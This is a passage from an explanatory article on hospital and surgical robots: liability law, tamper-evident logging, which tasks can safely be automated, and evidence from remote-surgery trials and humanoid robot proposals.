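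The ruling matters more as robots become more independent. Makers of medical products can often satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on. If no surgeon controls the robot, the hospital may be the only party able to act on some warnings. The ruling is binding only in Washington, and the law firm Morrison Foerster called it an outlier that courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow. The firm objected partly because the ruling exposed Intuitive to strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

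Proving what caused an injury can be harder than proving that the robot failed. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit considered a prostate operation during which a da Vinci robot displayed error messages. Neither the surgical team nor a company representative could get it working, so the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. The patient, Roland Mracek, later had erectile dysfunction and severe groin pain.

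Mracek relied on the "malfunction theory", which lets a patient prove a defect indirectly by showing that the product malfunctioned and ruling out misuse and other reasonable causes. He lost because he had no evidence that the malfunction had caused his injuries. The surgical report described the malfunction without giving a cause, and he submitted no expert reports. The court did not designate the decision as a precedent, but it shows that an error message may prove little.

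Plaintiffs still use the malfunction theory. In the Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026), a driver relied on it, claiming that her airbags had gone off by themselves. The theory could help a patient injured by a learned policy, because even engineers may be unable to find a specific defect in the neural network. Tampering would complicate the claim, since an intruder is another possible cause. The patient might then have to argue that the weakness the intruder used was itself a defect.

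### Liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with tampering more directly. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date, so older robots generally remain under the 1985 rules. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

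Software counts as a product under the directive, and a court assessing a defect must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if an update, or the lack of a necessary one, caused it and this was within the maker's control. If the maker issued a security patch and the hospital didn't install it, the maker may escape liability for that weakness. The hospital might then face a negligence claim under national law.

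An attack doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the patient if a defect in the robot also contributed to the injury. In the bile-duct case, the patient could therefore claim full compensation from the maker even if nobody found the intruder. A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. The defence could matter for learned policies, since researchers are still discovering ways to mislead them.

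The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Claims against surgeons and hospitals still fall mostly under national law. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it, according to AIhub. A patient may therefore find it easier to recover money from the robot's maker than to establish whether the hospital should have had a surgeon watching the robot.

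### Records for an inquiry

An inquiry into the bile-duct injury would need to compare records from several parts of the robot. A log of the motors' positions shows that the scissors closed on the wrong duct but not who or what sent them there. Comparing it with the other records would narrow down the cause:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's console sent the movement, and the image was accurate | An error by the surgeon |
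| The motors received a command that the console never sent | Tampering or a software fault |
| The motors received the right command, but the arm moved elsewhere | A mechanical fault |
| The image on the screen differs from a second camera's | Tampering or a camera fault |
| The learned policy chose the wrong duct from an accurate image | A poor policy, or one that somebody altered |

To check whether a robot's policy was altered, investigators need to know exactly which version was running so they can compare it with the maker's original. They also need synchronised clocks and records of software updates, network connections, and every alarm, approval and transfer of control.

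Incomplete logs could make the moral crumple zone worse, because a record that the surgeon didn't press the stop button looks damning by itself. A fuller log might show that the scissors left their expected path only 0.8 seconds before the cut, which would have given the surgeon almost no chance to stop them. Even students watching for attacks took longer than that, on average, to notice one. The log should therefore include what the surgeon's screen showed and when the error first became visible.

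An intruder who controls the robot's main computer may also be able to erase or rewrite its log. The surgeon could then take the blame for an attack, or the maker for a fault that didn't exist. A separate recorder with its own sensors would help, provided the main computer can add entries but not change old ones.

Cryptography can reveal changes made to entries after they were recorded. The recorder computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where eₙ is the new entry and H is the function that computes the code. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it. An intruder could recompute them all, so the recorder has to send the latest hash regularly to a computer that the intruder can't reach. This method doesn't detect entries that were false when the recorder received them, so the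 recorder also needs its own sensors.

The hospital and the maker may also have reasons to alter a log, since either might have to pay damages. Neither should hold the only copy. An independent custodian could store a sealed copy, with strict limits on access because the video shows the inside of a patient's body.

The records also have to last long enough to be used in a lawsuit. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical robots, the robots will have to record events automatically, and hospitals will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Other laws may require longer. Taylor sued a year after his operation and added Intuitive to the case later, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could have destroyed the evidence before he sued.

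## How the choice comes out for particular hospital tasks

A hospital doesn't have to choose one degree of independence for all its robots. It can decide task by task, using six criteria: how bad an error would be, how quickly it would do harm, whether staff could undo it, whether someone could step in, what an attacker could do with the robot, and what would happen if the robot were unavailable. The table gives a rough judgement for each task:

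| Task | Worst likely error | Time until harm | Can staff undo it? | Who can step in? | What an attacker could do | If the robot is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving supplies and empty beds | Knocks over a frail person | Seconds | A late delivery, but not a broken hip | Anyone nearby | Block corridors, hit people | Staff push the carts and beds |
| Delivering medicines | Brings the wrong drug | Minutes to hours | Until the patient takes it | The nurse who gives the drug | Misdirect or withhold drugs | Staff carry them |
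| Preparing intravenous drugs | Wrong drug or dose | Minutes to hours | Until the infusion starts | Pharmacist or nurse, with an independent check | Alter many doses | Staff prepare fewer doses by hand |
| Drawing blood | Injures a nerve, or mislabels a tube | Seconds, or hours for the label | A label, if someone notices | Nurse, or sometimes the patient | Misplace the needle, swap samples | A nurse draws the blood |
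| Holding a camera, passing instruments | Fails at a critical moment | Seconds | Usually | The surgeon | Block the view, push on tissue | An assistant does it |
| Suturing and dissection | Cuts an artery, or leaves a leaking join | Seconds, or days for a leak | Often a stitch, but not a cut | A surgeon beside the patient | Injure the patient | The surgeon works by hand |
| Surgery at a distance | The same as in local surgery | The same | The same | A surgeon beside the patient, if there is one | Also cut the connection | A local surgeon finishes, or nobody can |

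A hospital should consider the six answers in combination rather than average them, because a robot that is harmless in five respects can still kill someone through the sixth. For example, if a severe error takes an hour to reach the patient, the hospital needs a reliable check during that hour, but nobody has to watch the robot. If the same error does harm within a second, the robot needs built-in limits, and someone who can treat the patient has to be close by.

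### Deliveries and empty beds

A medical assistant at Hancock Health in Indiana used to walk to the laboratory with specimens 10 to 15 times a day. This took at least 90 minutes, according to a press release from the delivery company Arrive AI that PYMNTS cites. The hospital now uses the company's robots to carry specimens.

The larger savings are companies' projections. NEURA Robotics expects one of its bed-moving robots to free more than 1,300 staff hours a year, or about 3.6 hours a day. Serve Robotics expects each hospital that uses Moxi, a delivery robot made by Diligent, to pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year. If an hour of staff time costs $40, the hospital would have to save 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year to break even, or about 14 to 27 hours a day. Several robots working day and night might save that much, but any time staff spend rescuing stuck robots must be subtracted.

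The NEURA robot carries no patients, which removes the worst risks. It still needs reliable brakes and obstacle detection, because if the robot and bed together weigh 250 kg, they have 125 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, five times as much as a 50 kg robot at the same speed. A stalled bed could also block the corridor to the operating rooms. If there were a patient in the bed, someone would have to walk beside it anyway, in case the patient stopped breathing or tried to climb out.

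Medicines are harder to judge because a cart that moves slowly and stops for people can still deliver the wrong drug. A porter walking beside the cart wouldn't notice the mistake, since he can't see inside a locked drawer. A nurse can catch it at the bedside by scanning the drug and the patient's wristband. The scanner should check them against the hospital's prescription records rather than the server that directs the carts, because the flaws in the TUG server showed that an intruder might control it.

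A bedside scan doesn't help if the drug never arrives. Most deliveries can wait, but someone has to be free to carry blood to a bleeding patient.

### Preparing intravenous drugs

A robot at Beijing Anzhen Hospital uses three arms to label, retrieve and mix drugs for infusion. *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation*, an article in the state newspaper People's Daily, quotes the hospital's pharmacy director, Lin Yang, as saying the robot can prepare up to 180 doses an hour, more than twice the manual rate. The article gives no error rates, and speed alone can't justify leaving the robot unchecked. At peak output, an error rate of one dose in 1,000 would mean a mistake about every five and a half hours.

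High output makes safety much easier to demonstrate for this robot than for a surgical one. At 180 doses an hour, it would take a week of continuous work to produce 29,956 doses without an error, which would rule out an error rate of one in 10,000. A hospital that did ten robotic operations a week would need more than 57 years to complete that many operations. But somebody has to check each dose by a method that doesn't rely on the robot.

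The same speed makes an attack more dangerous. An intruder who changed the recipe for one drug could spoil every dose until someone noticed. The label would still match the prescription, so a nurse who scanned it would find nothing wrong. A separate scale could detect a wrong amount, and a separate barcode reader could identify the vials before mixing. If a pharmacist spent 20 seconds inspecting each dose instead, keeping up with the robot would take all of that pharmacist's time. It would make more sense for machines to check every dose and the pharmacist to inspect the most dangerous drugs and anything the machines reject.

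The robot can mix drugs without a clinician watching its arms, provided that every dose is independently checked before it reaches a patient. A breakdown is the harder problem, because at peak times the hospital would need more than two people trained in sterile mixing to replace the robot.

At Anzhen's sterilisation centre, a robot packs 200 to 300 sets of surgical instruments a day and does the work of four to six people, according to the centre's head nurse. People inspect the instruments before the robot packs them, so its mistakes seem unlikely to hurt anybody directly. But if it stopped and the hospital had nobody to do its work, operating rooms could run out of sterile instruments.

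### Drawing blood

The Dutch company Vitestro has built a robot that draws blood, using ultrasound to find a vein in the arm before inserting the needle. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, most people having blood taken can complain of pain or press a stop button. A small child or a confused patient can't be relied on to do either.

If a robot misses a vein, the patient usually gets a bruise and a second attempt. Occasionally the needle injures a nerve, which may cause lasting pain. Neither the patient nor a nurse could reliably stop the needle in time, so the robot needs a mechanical limit on how deep the needle can go. A nurse is more useful afterwards, when a patient faints or keeps bleeding. One nurse could look after several robots in the same room, as long as two patients rarely need help at once.

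The most dangerous error a blood-drawing robot can make may be mislabeling a sample. If it puts one patient's label on another's blood, a doctor could treat the wrong disease or order an incompatible transfusion. The robot therefore needs a limit on the needle and a separate check of the patient's identity before the tube leaves the chair.

A trial that reports only how often the robot finds a vein on the first attempt would leave out the main safety question, which is how often it injures a nerve. A large hospital doing 100 draws a day could rule out a nerve injury rate of one in 10,000 in about 300 days if nobody was injured. The trial would also have to include people whose veins are hard to find, since they are the most likely to need several attempts.

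### Holding a camera and passing instruments

If a camera-holding robot drifts, the surgeon sees it at once and can stop cutting until the view is clear. A limit on the robot's force should prevent a fault or an attack from making it push the endoscope hard into tissue.

Robots that pass instruments make errors that are easy to see. *Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Quirubot, which could recognise 27 instruments and 82 spoken commands. In controlled tests, it succeeded with 94.2% of commands overall, so about one in 17 failed. A surgeon who asks for scissors and gets forceps can ask again. During heavy bleeding, though, a few seconds matter, so a nurse should be close enough to hand over a clamp.

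A mistake in counting sponges and instruments can stay hidden until long after the operation, though the job looks equally routine. Kernbach and colleagues point out that fatigue and a heavy workload make manual counts unreliable, which is a good reason to add a robot's count but not yet to drop the nurse's. If the two counts differ, the team can search before closing the wound.

### Suturing and dissection

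Suturing and dissection both need a surgeon beside the patient, but suturing is the better candidate for supervised autonomy because the robot can pause after each stitch and the surgeon can remove a bad one. The main difficulty is that a join in the bowel may look sound but leak several days later. Surgeons can test some joins for leaks before they close the patient, and they should also do this when a robot has sewn the join.

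In dissection, the surgeon separates layers of tissue to expose what lies beneath. Approving a plan beforehand is less useful here, because an artery may become visible only when the instrument is almost touching it. Each small cut is irreversible and needs a new decision. This problem did not arise for the gallbladder robot SRT-H, because people had already done the dissection.

Unusual anatomy is another obstacle for both tasks. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms before moving them* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Mathias Unberath uses digital replicas to test whether a robot can handle unfamiliar situations. Such tests could include the crossed ducts and arteries that the SRT-H study left out. They would be more useful for finding failures than for proving safety, as the guidewire experiment showed.

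### Surgery at a distance

Remote surgery is teleoperation, so the robot has little or no independence. But remote surgery depends on a network more than any other task in the table, and the surgeon can't touch the patient. It is the clearest case in which keeping a human in control doesn't by itself ensure that someone can step in.

In the first randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km away. An operation counted as a success if it followed the plan, caused no obvious injury to large vessels or nearby organs, and involved no change of method and no postponement because of a malfunction.

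| | Remote | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 36 | 36 |
| Patients who completed the trial as assigned | 32 | 31 |
| Successes among them | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time | 151.5 minutes | 135 minutes |

The one failure happened before the patient was under anaesthetic, when equipment crushed a cable. The team operated three days later. Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 36 out of 36 and 34 out of 36, but these include statistical estimates for the nine patients who withdrew.

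Signals took an average of 20 to 48 milliseconds to make the round trip, depending on the route, and the connection lost an average of at most 1.5 video frames per operation. Differences in operating time, blood loss and complications were not statistically significant. Remote surgeons reported a lower workload, but they knew which kind of operation they were doing, and this may have influenced their answers.

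The trial is too small to show that failures are rare. The researchers decided in advance to accept a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery. By the formula for a run of successes, 32 successes in 32 operations are compatible with a failure rate of almost 9%. The trial also excluded 309 of the 381 patients it screened. The researchers' listed affiliations include Edge Medical, the company that makes the robot.

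Wang and colleagues planned for a lost connection. Dedicated lines with a backup carried the commands and video, software monitored the delay, and engineers inspected the lines before each operation. A second console stood in the patient's operating room so that a local surgeon could take over. But all 32 remote operations finished without a switch to local control, so the trial provides no evidence on how quickly or safely a local surgeon can take over mid-operation.

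The arrangement also requires a surgeon at both ends. It can bring a specialist's skill to a distant patient, but it doesn't reduce the number of surgeons an operation needs. A small hospital that relied on a remote surgeon because it had none of its own would lose the trial's main protection, and an attacker who cut the connection could leave a patient on the table with nobody able to finish the operation.

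*Remote Telesurgery Versus Local Minimally Invasive Surgery*, a systematic review that searched for studies up to August 2025, found only one study that compared remote with local surgery in living patients. That retrospective study covered 160 operations on broken pelvises, half of them done remotely over 5G. Patients in the remote group lost less blood, and complications were similar, but surgeons may have chosen different patients for each method. The review considers the benefits to health systems unproven. In March 2026, SS Innovations, which makes the SSi Mantra robot, announced approvals in Indonesia and the Philippines and claimed more than 150 successful remote operations (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), but its count has no comparison group.

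A shorter distance removes much of the risk. At Anzhen, a doctor in the room next to the patient steers a robot for opening heart arteries, while assistants and nurses stay at the table. If the link fails, the doctor can reach the patient in seconds. Zeng Yong, who directs the hospital's coronary heart disease centre, hopes specialists will one day treat patients in remote areas this way, but says the local hospital would need medical staff on site as well as the equipment and connection.

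The US FDA had not approved any device for long-distance surgery by October 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). In June 2025, it had allowed a surgeon in Florida to remove the prostate of a man in Angola under an investigational exemption, which permits the use of an unapproved device in a study. In September 2026, BioWorld's *Robotic surgery* (2026) reported that XCath's robot for treating strokes remotely had received a breakthrough designation, which can speed up the FDA's review but isn't an approval.

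Strokes are probably the best argument for remote treatment. A stroke patient may suffer permanent brain damage on the way to a specialist, whereas a man with prostate cancer can usually make the trip. A hospital could reasonably accept weaker backup when a patient could not otherwise be treated in time. It would still need someone beside the patient who could safely withdraw the wire if the connection failed.

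The rules for such cases are not yet settled. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported in late September that the agency had published a draft and planned a workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. The workshop, scheduled for 2 and 3 December 2026, is meant to help the agency weigh benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026). Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Lighter requirements might be reasonable for a robot whose console is in the same room, but they would be hard to defend for one controlled from another city.

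### Admitting humanoids in stages

A humanoid could in principle do several of these jobs, so a hospital needs to decide which it may do first. Kernbach and colleagues proposed an order in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. Before a humanoid enters a working operating room, its developers would test basic skills such as grasping and handing over objects. They would then test it in varied surroundings, including simulations and lower-risk places such as homes. Finally, it would rehearse in a realistic operating room without a patient, where testers would measure separately whether it understood instructions and whether it carried them out.

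In stage 1, the humanoid would clean and help prepare the room between operations. In stage 2, it would take on work that nurses do during surgery, such as fetching supplies, operating equipment and passing sterile instruments. It would advance only after meeting safety thresholds set beforehand, and it would not be allowed to perform surgical manoeuvres until it had succeeded at every earlier stage.

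The order fits the six criteria fairly well. If a robot drops a mop in an empty room, nobody is hurt and staff can pick it up. But the main text doesn't say how high the thresholds should be, and the robots in its examples still need to improve a lot. In one set of results, training raised a robot's success at placing objects from 32% to 71%. At that rate it would still misplace 29 objects in every 100, which would be a nuisance during cleaning but a serious infection risk near an open wound.

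Robot failures may also do more harm in homes than the proposal assumes. The 12 studies Kernbach and colleagues cite from homes and assisted living took place under supervision, and some concerned conversation or exercise. An older person living alone with a 60-pound machine may have nobody to help if it falls on them.

The main text includes no test of security against attack at any stage. It does call for a way for staff to override the robot, a safe state to return to after a malfunction, logs that auditors can check, and protection against unstable communications. These would help during some attacks, but a robot that passes a test of how it handles a weak signal can still accept a false command.

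This omission matters more for a humanoid than for a delivery cart. A hacked cart still can't pick up a scalpel, but a humanoid cleaner has the same arms, cameras and strength as a humanoid nurse. If only software confines it to cleaning, an intruder who controls the software can ignore the restriction. Stage 1 therefore carries a low risk of accidents, but not necessarily of attacks. Kernbach and colleagues expect that a humanoid confined to non-clinical cleaning would generally fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, so the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to it.

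A hospital could test whether attackers can break into the robot's systems during the first laboratory trials, and repeat the tests whenever the robot gets a new job or connection. During stage 1, it could also use a door that the humanoid can't open to keep it out of the room while a patient is there. This would hardly affect the cleaning, which takes place between operations anyway.

For later stages, Kernbach and colleagues imagine experienced nurses managing humanoids in several operating rooms, perhaps from a command centre. They compare this to anaesthetists overseeing several rooms while nurse anaesthetists stay with the patients. But a nurse anaesthetist is a trained clinician who can treat an emergency before the anaesthetist arrives. A humanoid would itself need someone to intervene, so at least one person in each room would have to be able to stop it and take over its work.

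*The humanoid robots are coming … to the perioperative suite?* (Paone, 2026) reports that PeritasAI and the hospital group AdventHealth plan to explore how humanoids could help before, during and after surgery. The partnership has no results yet. Kernbach and colleagues think that wheeled robots may suit the first well-defined jobs better, because they are more stable and humanoids still often lose their balance. A hospital that only wants supplies moved between rooms has little reason to buy a robot with legs and hands, and choosing a simpler one also limits what an intruder could do with it.
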